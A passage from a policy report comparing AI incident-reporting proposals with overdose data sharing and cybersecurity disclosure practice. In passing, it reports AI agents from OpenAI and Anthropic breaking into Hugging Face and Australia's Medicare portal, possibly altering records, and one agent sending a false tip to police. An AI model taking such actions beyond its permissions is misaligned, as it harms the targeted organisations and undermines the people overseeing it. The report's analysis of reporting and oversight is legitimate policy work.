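The database is good at showing that a problem exists and recurs. The Guardian, for example, drew on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale". Public facts sometimes also reveal the cause. McGregor mentions a system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate. An engineer who reads about that case knows to test a traffic camera on printed clothing without needing the other company's internal records.

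The causes of incidents involving AI agents are harder to determine from public reports. An editor relying on press coverage of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 would have recorded the wrong motive. The database could correct its entry after METR's August report, but only because OpenAI had given METR the transcripts.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that incidents reported in the media are probably a small fraction of the total. If entries about a type of fraud double in a year, the fraud may have doubled, or journalists may have become more interested in it.

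### Why companies and governments have not contributed

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would collect their own incident data and share it with the database. Eight years later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as he had hoped. He mainly blames lawsuits. A plaintiff suing for damages has to show harm, and an incident catalogue lists harms. A company that writes a frank account of what went wrong may have to hand it over in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents, and this gives the people who understand a failure best the strongest reason not to write about it.

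The risk of liability has grown. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar cases awaited the outcome. Courts are increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective, and McGregor expects them to apply the same reasoning to AI companies. Many companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the words "harm" or "incident".

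McGregor offers no data showing that lawsuits matter more than trade secrets or embarrassment, but the Forum agreement fits his explanation. Forum members share information about jailbreaks and threats from attackers, cases in which a company can present itself as a victim or a careful tester. None of the agreement's three categories mentions injuries to individual users, such as the suicides that have led to lawsuits over chatbots. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on their agents' break-ins fit his explanation less well, because they described harm to identifiable companies. But those companies had less reason to sue than a bereaved family does, and Hugging Face's chief executive had already said he saw no malicious intent.

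McGregor thinks governments have held back for a related reason. Companies mostly think everyone benefits when a government collects data on security flaws, but powerful companies resist when it collects data on harm from products, because that data is evidence against them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to publish such data, and that authority is still contested.

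He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, clearly label the data as limited to security, and expand to other harms once they have the staff and experience. He welcomes H.R. 9333 for its voluntary approach and its attention to definitions. Starting with security is politically realistic. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but probably not the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, since nobody attacked the system. A government that never expanded beyond security would collect the data companies least mind sharing and learn little about chatbots that harm their users.

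He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could work well inside a company. An engineer might receive an instruction such as "the agent must ask before submitting any form" and never read about the false tip to the police that prompted it. But outsiders would be worse off if the frankest discussion moved into privileged messages between staff and lawyers, which even METR's embedded team at Anthropic cannot read.

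### An industry exchange that admits researchers

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors to the draft included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend fixes. Unlike the Forum, it would admit independent researchers as members and governments as observers with no control.

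Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would agree to notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it had. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If SAFE had existed and the four days ran from that date, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 18 August, more than three weeks before it told the Australian government.

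The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" and that a member must report even if its model believed the target was simulated. Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents would therefore not have excused it from reporting them.

SAFE has two serious weaknesses. It offers no formal safe harbour, so a company's report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The alliance is counting on companies to take part anyway, because security firms already exchange information about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive also noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, although their models had caused the incidents that made the exchange seem urgent. Victims are better represented, but other members could not learn from Hugging Face's server logs why the agents attacked.

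### A confidential federal hub

Croxton and colleagues proposed that NIST run a voluntary hub where companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public could report AI incidents. People filing reports could choose to share their names only with the hub's staff, and the form would have few required fields and many optional ones. Companies might be less nervous about reporting to NIST because it does not regulate them. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same case and adds people harmed by AI systems to the list of contributors.

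| Pool | Who can contribute | Who can see the details | Protection for a company that reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Six AI companies | The same six companies | Private terms on use and confidentiality | In use since 2025 |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Anyone | None | Work began in 2018 |
| SAFE | Members, including researchers | SAFE, with some public reports | Confidentiality, but no formal safe harbour | Draft in August 2026 |
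| Federal hub | Anyone | Government; contributors and the public see less | Confidentiality and steps to limit retaliation | Proposed in 2024 |

Money is not the main obstacle to the hub, which would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. At more than $500,000 a day, OpenAI's review of its old records would cost $25 million in less than 50 days.

A harder problem is that the company that reports an incident bears the cost while others get most of the benefit. Suppose six companies each have one incident a year. Reporting an incident costs a company $3 million in legal risk and staff time, and saves each of the other five $1 million by helping them avoid the same mistake. If all six report, each saves $5 million and pays $3 million, so each is $2 million better off. But a company that stays silent while the others report still saves $5 million and avoids the $3 million cost. If all six reason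 this way, none of them reports and they all miss out on the $2 million gain.

Croxton and colleagues suggest giving contributors earlier or fuller access to the data. If a company got no data unless it reported, reporting would be worth $2 million to it as long as the others also reported. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Either incentive would encourage companies to report something, but a company could keep its access or deposit by reporting a trivial incident while hiding a serious one.

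The hub's legal protection is also too weak as proposed. Its staff could pass reports to the Justice Department and the FTC, with unspecified "steps" to minimise retribution against companies that volunteered information. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose lawyers would want firmer protection. H.R. 9477, the U.S. House bill that would make some reports mandatory, has a much stronger clause, under which nobody could use a report, or material created only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that submitted it. Police and intelligence agencies could receive the report under the same limits. A victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently, such as its own server logs.

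A voluntary hub could borrow most of that clause, but probably not all of it. The bill also bars every level of government from using the information to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting law or respond to risks to national security or public safety. Depending on how courts read those exceptions, a regulator that learned of a careless practice from a report might be unable to make the company stop it. A ban only on using the report in lawsuits and prosecutions would remove most of the fear McGregor describes while still letting regulators act against the practice.

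Whistleblowers need different rules from companies that report their own mistakes, because a company wants assurance that it won't be punished, while an employee who reports a cover-up usually wants an investigation. If the same use restriction covered both reports, the company would be protected from evidence it had tried to hide. Croxton and colleagues recognise the difference and want a law against retaliation by employers. The hub would also have to stop a company from quickly filing its own report once it suspected that an employee had talked, and then claiming protection for the whole affair.

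Independent researchers would gain more from the hub than from the Forum or the state reporting laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, and that telling one developer doesn't inform the others. A hub could pass a single report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. Under the proposal to reward contributors, a group like Transluce could earn access to confidential reports by submitting its own findings. It probably still wouldn't see full transcripts, because a form that asks for very little would let companies leave them out.

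Governments may also try pooling reports among themselves. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that willing countries start with a pilot for securely sharing information about AI failures and near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. He spoke after a meeting of leaders who had called for tighter control of frontier AI. Neither the United States nor China had signed that call, so the pilot might begin without the governments that have the most power to demand records from the largest developers.

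## Drug policy: police and health services working on the same overdoses

When somebody overdoses on an illegal drug, police want to know who sold it, so they look for leftover powder, a phone with the dealer's number and a witness who will talk. Health services want whoever is in the room to call an ambulance at once, tell the crew honestly what the person took, and hand over any leftover drugs for testing. A friend who expects to be charged with possession has a reason not to do any of this, and if they don't, neither the police nor the health services learn anything.

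Health services often aim for harm reduction, which means lessening the damage drug use does, whether or not anyone stops or punishes the use. Police can cooperate without sharing that aim. Agencies in the United States and Europe exchange information about dangerous drugs in several ways while police still pursue dealers. These arrangements differ most in how much the police can see about the people who took the drugs.

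### A national overdose map run by a drug-enforcement programme

The Overdose Detection Mapping Application Program (ODMAP) is an American map of suspected overdoses. The Washington/Baltimore High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area (HIDTA) launched it in 2017. HIDTAs are regional programmes, overseen by the White House drug office, that help federal and local agencies work together against drug trafficking. By 2025, more than 5,300 agencies had reported about 3 million overdoses, according to Esri's *ODMAP* (2025).

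An ambulance worker or police officer who attends an overdose enters it on a phone, or the agency's own system uploads it. LAPPA's *ODMAP and Protected Health Information Under HIPAA* (2022), a legal guide, lists four required facts: when the overdose happened, where it happened, whether the person died, and whether a first responder gave naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The responder can add details such as the victim's age and sex, the suspected drug and a case number. The overdose then appears as a point on a map that authorised staff at any participating agency can open.

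The main benefit of sharing overdose data is speed. A sudden cluster of overdoses may mean that an unusually strong batch has arrived. Laboratory results from a coroner can take weeks, but a health department that sees the cluster the same day can send out naloxone and warnings.

The rules shown to new users, Washington/Baltimore HIDTA's *Overdose Detection Mapping Application Program (ODMAP) Operating Policies and Procedures*, go too far in claiming that the map contains no personally identifiable information and cannot contain any. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lists 18 identifiers that a hospital can remove to de-identify a record. As LAPPA's guide explains, these include exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, and ODMAP requires both. A neighbour may be able to work out who overdosed from a point on a rural road, and an officer at the reporting agency could use a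 case number to find a named file.

HIPAA lets hospitals disclose identifiable information for public health purposes and, under certain conditions, to police. It does not bind police officers, so it does not settle what they may do with the map. If an officer learns about an overdose from a relative at the scene, HIPAA does not stop the officer from passing that information on.

Some states have therefore added use restrictions. Maryland's law, in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-3602*, bars anyone from using an ambulance crew's overdose report in a criminal investigation or prosecution, and bars police from obtaining it for that purpose. It does not give the same protection to reports that police file. California protects the data that coroners and its ambulance authority send to ODMAP, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*. Colorado's law, in Public.Law's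 *C.R.S. Section 25-20.5-1601*, is broader and easier to explain to a frightened caller, because it forbids police to use ODMAP data for welfare checks, warrant checks or criminal investigations.

ODMAP's own policies are looser. They allow release of the data to people who need it for criminal justice work, and let the HIDTA combine the data with its other databases to make products for law enforcement as well as public health. NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, has promoted the map for the real-time information it gives police.

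University researchers have less access than police. Hospitals can join, but the March 2021 revision of the policies, also published by Washington/Baltimore HIDTA, excludes the research units that universities often attach to hospitals. It allows the HIDTA itself to use the data for academic research, so a researcher might persuade the HIDTA to run an analysis but cannot open the map. A person calling an ambulance would choose nearly the reverse, since a university cannot arrest anyone.

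### Pairing a health analyst with an intelligence officer

The Overdose Response Strategy relies on people more than on a shared database. *Rising to the Challenge Together* (2026), from the White House drug office (ONDCP), counts 61 teams covering every state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Each team pairs a drug intelligence officer with a public health analyst. ISSUP's job notice *Public Health Analyst- Nevada* explains that the drug office funds the officer and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funds the analyst.

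The officer follows drug seizures and police intelligence, while the analyst studies overdose data and helps local services act on it. Suppose police seize powder and a laboratory finds that it contains carfentanil, an opioid far stronger than fentanyl. The officer can tell the analyst what the laboratory found and roughly where the powder was being sold. The analyst can then warn hospitals and outreach workers without learning whose house police searched. If several patients in a short period do not wake up after naloxone, that may suggest dealers have started adding a sedative, and the analyst can tell the officer without naming any patient.

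The teams get some of their information before the public does. According to slides from a July 2026 briefing by the Overdose Response Strategy (2026), the data's owners share it voluntarily before release, it can be incomplete, and the programme owns none of it. The director of a Drug Enforcement Administration laboratory presented at that briefing. An owner that dislikes how others use its data can presumably stop sharing it, which makes it easy for owners to join but leaves health services with no right to the data.

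ONDCP says the strategy has helped local agencies spot carfentanil and new sedatives and respond to sudden rises in overdoses. It also reports that US overdose deaths fell by nearly 27% in 2024, but it doesn't estimate how much of the fall came from the teams. Every state has a team, so states with teams can't be compared with states without them. A better test would compare states whose teams started work at different times.

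### Europe's early warning system for new drugs

In Europe, police and health services report to the same system through separate channels. Each EU country has a national focal point that gathers drug information from laboratories, hospitals and other sources. It also has a national unit that works with Europol, the EU's police agency. An EU regulation requires both to report new psychoactive substances promptly to the EU Drugs Agency and Europol. The Drugs Agency sends its assessments to the focal points, the national units and the European Commission.

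Operating guidelines from the agency's predecessor, the EMCDDA, describe the steps under an earlier version of the law. When a laboratory finds an unfamiliar substance in a police seizure, a blood sample or something a user handed in, the focal point reports it. If the substance appears to be new, the agency sends the whole network a formal notification that includes the substance's chemical identity and the methods for detecting it, so that other laboratories can add it to their routine tests. Countries then report seizures, poisonings and deaths linked to the substance, and the agency looks for signs of serious harm.

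If those signs appear, the current regulation gives the agency five weeks to produce an initial report, starting when it asks other EU bodies what they know. Europol supplies information about criminal groups, and the medicines agency checks whether the substance has a medical use. The Commission can then ask for a full risk assessment, which may lead to a ban.

National authorities must not send personal data or material marked as sensitive. According to the EMCDDA's guidelines, confidentiality should therefore cause no difficulty, and marking too many documents as restricted would limit who could use them. Only the network and selected national experts can access the database, but the regulation allows for alerts to people who use drugs.

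This works because the most useful information is about the drug's chemistry. A chemist in Lisbon who wants to recognise a new opioid needs its structure and a test method, not the name of the person who was carrying it in Tallinn. There are also enough new drugs to justify a permanent system. Euronews (2026) reported that the agency identified 50 new drugs in 2025, about one a week, and was monitoring more than 1,000, including over 100 synthetic opioids.

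Separating information about the person from information about the substance does not remove every conflict with the police. Hospital information can contribute to a ban that makes possessing the substance a crime in more places. A user who hands over a sample is protected as an individual but may still help make the drug illegal.

### Testing drugs with police consent

Drug-checking services are the most direct way to get samples, and the EMCDDA's guidelines list them among the sources a focal point should use. In its review of the year, EUDA's *2025*, the EU Drugs Agency said it had continued to add drug-checking results to its rapid monitoring.

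Drug testing at a festival depends on a local agreement with police. In July 2016, a British nonprofit called The Loop tested drugs at the Secret Garden Party festival in Cambridgeshire, where police agreed not to pursue people for bringing drugs to the testing tent. Each visitor handed over a small sample, which The Loop did not return. Chemists analysed it on site, and a health worker explained the result and discussed the risks with the visitor in private. When The Loop found something dangerous, it could warn the emergency services and everyone else at the festival without identifying the visitor.

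Fiona Measham, a criminologist who co-founded The Loop, evaluated the service in *Drug safety testing, disposals and dealing in an English field* (2019). Visitors submitted nearly 250 samples at the festival. About one in five was not what the visitor had expected, and roughly two thirds of the people who had been missold a drug handed over more of it to be destroyed. Police would also welcome that result because the drugs left the site without a search or an arrest.

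The study cannot show how many overdoses the service prevented, because it had no comparison group and people who queue to have their drugs tested are probably more cautious than those who do not. But the one-in-five figure and the surrendered drugs show that people will give information and evidence to a service near the police if they trust the agreement.

| Arrangement | Who supplies information | Who sees it in detail | What stays hidden |
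|---|---|---|---|
| ODMAP | Ambulance crews, police, hospitals and coroners | Authorised staff at participating agencies, including police | Names; the whole map is closed to the public and university research units |
| Overdose Response Strategy | Owners of police and health data, by choice | The two-person team and the colleagues it briefs | Whatever an owner decides not to share |
| EU early warning system | Health focal points and Europol units | Members of the network, including Europol | Personal data; the database is closed to the public |
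| Festival drug checking | People who bring drugs | The visitor and the testing staff | The visitor's identity, from the police |

### Overdoses after police seizures

Police records can also show whether enforcement itself does harm. Ambulance workers in Indianapolis told the researcher Brad Ray that police seizures seemed to set off clusters of overdoses, according to Crime and Justice News' *Does Traditional Drug Enforcement Make the Opioid Crisis Worse?*. Ray published a study testing that suspicion about five years later.

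*Spatiotemporal Analysis Exploring the Effect of Law Enforcement Drug Market Disruptions* (Ray, Korzeniewski and colleagues, 2023) combined three sets of records from 2020 and 2021. Police property room records covered 2,110 seizures of opioids and 3,039 of stimulants such as cocaine. The coroner recorded 1,171 fatal overdoses, and the ambulance service recorded 12,590 nonfatal ones.

The researchers used a statistic called the Knox test, which counts pairs of events that are close together in both space and time:

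κ = the number of seizure–overdose pairs less than δ metres and τ days apart

They then shuffled the dates of the seizures 200 times, leaving their locations and all the overdoses unchanged, and counted again. Seizures and overdoses tend to happen in the same neighbourhoods, so some pairs will always be close together. The shuffled counts show how many to expect for that reason alone. The team also subtracted the number of overdoses before each seizure from the number after it, to see which tended to come first.

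Ray and colleagues found twice as many fatal overdoses as expected within 500 metres and seven days of an opioid seizure. Over 21 days the difference was much smaller, with 23.6 deaths per 100 seizures when chance would have produced between 18.0 and 22.7. There were also more fatal overdoses after opioid seizures than before them. The pattern for stimulants was weaker and less consistent.

The researchers suggest that people who lose their usual dealer go into withdrawal and lose some of their tolerance, then buy from someone whose drugs may be stronger. This mechanism is convincing, but the study could not establish cause. A strong new batch might lead to both overdoses and police activity in the same week, and shuffling dates would not rule that out. The researchers also counted each item logged in the property room separately, so one raid could count several times.

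A later study in San Francisco makes chance a less likely explanation. In *Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality*, Kral, Humphrey and colleagues (2025) examined 1,833 opioid deaths and more than 2,600 seizures involving a charge of drug distribution, using a different model that counted only seizures that preceded a death. The risk of a fatal overdose within 100 metres was 74% higher one day after a seizure, with a wide margin of error (6% to 183%), and 27% higher over seven days. The association weakened steadily with distance and time, as expected if seizures contribute to the deaths. Ray also co-wrote this study, so replication by an unconnected team would still be valuable.

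Neither study needed the names of suspects or people who overdosed. San Francisco's police had already published the seizure data. In Indianapolis, the researchers obtained more detailed records from each agency, with ethics approval and CDC funding. The finding came from joining police and health records, each of which showed only half of the pattern. ODMAP records far more overdoses, but its rules exclude the kind of university team that made this discovery.

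Ray and colleagues suggest that police promptly tell overdose prevention services about seizures, so that outreach workers can go to the area. The CDC already runs something similar, the Opioid Rapid Response Program, which helps patients find treatment after the authorities act against a pain clinic or a doctor who prescribes opioids. A notice sent after a street seizure would not tip off the suspect and would need only a place, a time and a drug. If the San Francisco figures are right, it should arrive the same day. Police often announce seizures to the press, so they could also reach drug users directly. *Missed opportunities*, a study of 211 news articles about seizures, describes that coverage as a neglected chance to give health advice.

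### Fear of arrest and emergency calls

Good Samaritan laws protect people from some drug charges when they call for help during an overdose. Almost every US state has one, but the laws vary widely. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Interventions to Reduce Overdose Mortality Good Samaritan Laws* (2024), since updated to the end of 2025, records separately whether each law prevents arrest, charge or prosecution, and whether it covers drug equipment or breaches of probation. A law that prevents only prosecution may not reassure someone who could still spend a night in jail, and immunity for possession is little help to a caller on probation if the call sends them to prison.

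Indiana's law was among the narrowest in the period Ray and colleagues studied. It protected a person who gave naloxone, stayed at the scene and cooperated, but not the person who had overdosed. Anyone calling for help for a friend therefore had to consider that the friend might be arrested. Carrying a syringe without authorisation was also a felony.

Ray and colleagues describe fear of arrest as a well-established reason people don't call for help. It is harder to measure how much Good Samaritan laws reduce that fear. McClellan and colleagues (2018) compared changes in US states with and without these laws and estimated that the laws were associated with about 15% fewer opioid overdose deaths. The result was borderline statistically significant, and states that pass these laws often expand access to naloxone at around the same time. The study also measured deaths rather than calls, so it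 could not show that people had become less afraid. Later research suggests that protection from arrest matters more than protection only from charge or prosecution, which is consistent with arrest being the caller's most immediate reason for fear.

Official data can also become misleading if people stop calling for an ambulance. Suppose a city has 1,000 overdoses a year, and people call an ambulance for 600 of them. One in 100 dies when an ambulance comes and one in 20 when it does not, so 26 people die. Police then start checking everyone at the scene for outstanding warrants, and calls fall to 450. Ambulance crews log a quarter fewer overdoses, but deaths rise to 32. An official who saw only the ambulance reports would think the policy was working. Colorado's ban on using ODMAP for warrant checks therefore protects the quality of the data as well as the people in it. It does not stop an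 officer from checking names at the scene.

The Network for Public Health Law's *State Non Fatal Overdose Reporting Requirements* (2023) found that several states, including Arizona, Michigan and Tennessee, require at least some health workers to report identifying information about nonfatal overdoses to a government agency. Wisconsin requires similar reports from police. A health department can use a name to offer someone treatment, but patients who don't know where their names will go may avoid hospital after another overdose.

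### Legal protection for research and treatment records

Researchers who interview drug users often need to know about crimes. In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality protects what participants tell them. Congress created this protection in 1970 for drug research and later extended it to other fields. Since 2017, the National Institutes of Health has issued certificates automatically for studies it funds if they collect identifiable, sensitive information. Other health researchers can apply for one.

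A researcher with a certificate must refuse to give identifiable information to police, prosecutors or courts unless the participant consents. Courts also cannot admit the information as evidence without that consent. The protection continues after the study ends.

An early case shows that confidentiality can keep useful evidence from the police. A witness to a killing in New York in 1972 said she had seen the gunman at a methadone clinic, and prosecutors demanded photographs of patients. Robert Newman, who headed the clinic's programme, refused on the basis of confidentiality granted under the 1970 law, and New York's highest court upheld his refusal the following year. The photographs might have helped to catch a murderer, but every other patient would have learned that attending the clinic could lead to the police showing their picture to a witness.

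Researchers with a certificate can still obey laws that require them to report child abuse or infectious diseases, and they can share data for other research that follows the rules on protecting participants. The certificate covers only the information the researcher holds, so police can still question the participant, seize a phone or use their own files.

A separate set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, covers treatment records from federally assisted programmes that present themselves as offering treatment for alcohol or drug problems. Police generally cannot use a patient's records to investigate or prosecute that patient without consent or a special court order, and a subpoena alone is not enough. Before issuing such an order for a criminal case against a patient, the judge must find, among other things, that the crime is extremely serious. Staff can disclose information in a medical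 emergency, report child abuse, and call the police about a crime on the premises or against a colleague. The rules also permit some disclosures for research and audits.

Under these rules, the record of an overdose may have weaker protection than the record of the counselling that follows, because an ambulance crew that gives naloxone is usually not a treatment programme under Part 2.

Strict confidentiality rules can also prevent learning when people misunderstand them. Many American counties have overdose fatality review teams, in which health, police and social services examine individual deaths together to find where someone could have intervened. These teams come closer to a full incident investigation than any of the arrangements above, because they compare one person's records across agencies. According to LAPPA's *Overdose Fatality Review Access to Information*, agencies sometimes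 interpret HIPAA and Part 2 too strictly or incorrectly, which impedes reviews. LAPPA suggests that state laws spell out which records a team may see. Officials who are unsure whether sharing is legal have good reason to refuse, since they are unlikely to be punished for refusing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of the drug-policy works cited here compares overdoses with AI incidents, so the comparison below is this report's own, and no study supports it.

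Overdoses and AI incidents differ most in who holds the information and what they want. Someone whose friend has stopped breathing already wants an ambulance but may be deterred by fear of punishment, which a Good Samaritan law can remove. When OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the company held the evidence and other people faced the risk. OpenAI might have told the government sooner if it had been sure of immunity, but it lacked a caller's urgent personal reason to seek help. In return for immunity, a developer would therefore have to provide much more than the four facts an ambulance worker enters in ODMAP. A legislature could make immunity depend on prompt notice to victims and full access to the transcripts.

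The limited scope of Good Samaritan laws is another reason against copying them for companies. They mostly excuse drug possession and do not cover dealing. An AI developer such as OpenAI is more like the supplier than the user in one respect, because it makes the product and earns money from it. The comparison with a drug dealer is limited, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

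Legal compulsion also works better on a company than on a frightened person at an overdose. No law can make that person call an ambulance in time, and if they stay silent there may be no record. A developer's systems usually create transcripts automatically, and a law can require the company to keep them and hand them over. Fear of liability can still discourage testing and candour. That is a reason to protect what employees tell investigators, as aviation does for pilots who report their mistakes, but not to exempt the company's logs.

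Individuals who deal with AI are more like drug users, since a chatbot user with violent thoughts may also keep quiet for fear of the police. A study that linked flagged accounts to police records might qualify for a certificate of confidentiality as behavioural research. Independent researchers who test models for illegal images resemble drug-checking staff, who also have to handle prohibited material to find out how dangerous it is. Britain plans to authorise these testers in law, whereas The Loop had to negotiate permission with the local police.

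The EU's drug warnings also have a fairly close equivalent in AI, where developers can share the wording of a malicious instruction without naming the customers it affected. But the same instruction may affect two models differently, whereas a molecule is the same in every country. Removing names also does less to hide the identity of an AI developer than that of a person who overdosed, because there are only a few AI developers and ODMAP contains millions of overdoses.

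The Indianapolis study is the more useful precedent for serious AI incidents. Its researchers combined police records with those of the services that dealt with the consequences, and found something neither had established alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this on a small scale when they compared technical traces in July. An outside team with the developer's transcripts and the victim's server logs could check each against the other, including any records the agents had altered.

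## Cybersecurity: disclosing flaws and sharing attack data

Security teams at different companies have compared technical traces for decades, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026. Cybersecurity also has a standard way for outsiders to report a flaw in a product. It took years of conflict to develop, and it suits ordinary software better than an AI model that misbehaves.

### Deadlines for disclosing a flaw

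In the 1990s, a researcher who told a software company about a security flaw often heard nothing back. Because public embarrassment was the surest way to get a fix, some researchers published full details of flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Attackers could read these lists too. Companies sometimes took legal action. In 2005, Cisco had Michael Lynn's slides about a flaw in its internet routers torn out of the printed books for the Black Hat conference. Lynn described the flaw at the conference anyway, and Cisco and his former employer went to court to stop him from spreading the details.

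Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the researcher who finds a flaw and the company that makes the product. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it. The company confirms the flaw, identifies the affected versions and writes a fix. The two agree on a date for the company to release the fix with a public notice, which usually includes a CVE number, a standard identifier for the flaw. The researcher then publishes the technical details and gets the credit. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.

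A deadline stops the maker from postponing the fix indefinitely. CERT normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so users have time to install the fix. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days, because users need to know they are in danger.

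Deadlines seem to get flaws fixed faster. Arora and colleagues (2010) compared software makers' response times and estimated that disclosure made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google's Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 three years earlier. However, makers may respond faster to Google than they would to a student.

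Paying people to find flaws also eased the hostility. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, and by 2016 even the US Department of Defense was paying outsiders to attack some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered for the department's first trial, and they found 138 valid flaws.

### Good-faith research and the law

A company's promise not to sue a researcher does not bind prosecutors. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access, with no exception for people who mean well. On 19 May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that class of product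 or its users safer. The policy does not cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

The policy is only an instruction to prosecutors, so a later administration can withdraw it and a defendant cannot rely on it as a legal right. It does not stop a company from suing under the same Act, or a state from bringing charges under its own law. In 2021, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website. The newspaper had told the state and held the story until officials fixed the problem. A federal policy would not have bound the county prosecutor, who eventually declined to bring charges.

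AI research often falls outside the definition. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data has found a security flaw. If she shows that the chatbot encourages delusions, her finding is at least as important, but it is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense. The policy separately says that breaking a website's terms of service is normally not enough for a federal charge, so she is more likely to lose her account than to be prosecuted.

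### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies that share data about attacks on them have different legal worries, which the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", including indicators of compromise, attack methods and software flaws. It exempts this sharing from competition law, preserves legal privilege and keeps commercial information confidential once the government has it (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). It also exempts shared data from freedom of information requests and limits liability for sharing (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*).

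To qualify for the protection, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. To be immune from lawsuits over data they give the government, they generally have to send it through the Department of Homeland Security's system. A company that goes straight to the FBI usually doesn't get this immunity, but it keeps most of the other protections.

Police may use shared indicators only for listed purposes, including identifying the source of an attack, preventing deaths or serious economic harm, and protecting children from serious threats. They can also use them to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets. Federal, state and local authorities may not use the data to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, but they can use it to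 inform new rules on computer security.

A bank that reports how hackers got in can therefore help prosecutors charge the hackers without giving its own regulator the evidence for a fine. None of the state AI reporting laws distinguishes between these two uses of a report. The distinction is easier to draw when the company reporting an attack is its victim. In the July 2026 intrusion, however, OpenAI held the best records of an attack by its own agents. The Act would fit Hugging Face's network traces much better than OpenAI's transcripts, most of which would probably not count as threat indicators.

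The exemption from competition law might also resolve part of the question that has slowed sharing in the Frontier Model Forum. It would more clearly cover warnings about attempts to break into a model's servers than warnings about customers who train imitation models on the model's answers.

*Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (Geltzer, 2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. These figures do not measure how many of them stopped an attack. Many indicators soon go out of date because attackers can change a network address in minutes.

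### Whether the Act is still in force

A stopgap measure keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Act first expired on 30 September 2025, was revived by Congress that November, and lapsed again early in 2026 before a retroactive renewal on 3 February. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who wants to address free speech concerns, as the main obstacle to a longer renewal. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate had not begun floor consideration of its version.

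Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says that the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. That counts against the claim that companies will stop sharing as soon as their immunity ends. However, the lapse lasted only about six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law. Mayer Brown (2025) also noted that data shared before the expiry kept its protection.

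A longer lapse could affect AI more directly. In July 2026, industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, depends on the Act. Gold Eagle brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software flaws quickly.

### The Kaseya attack and the FBI's key

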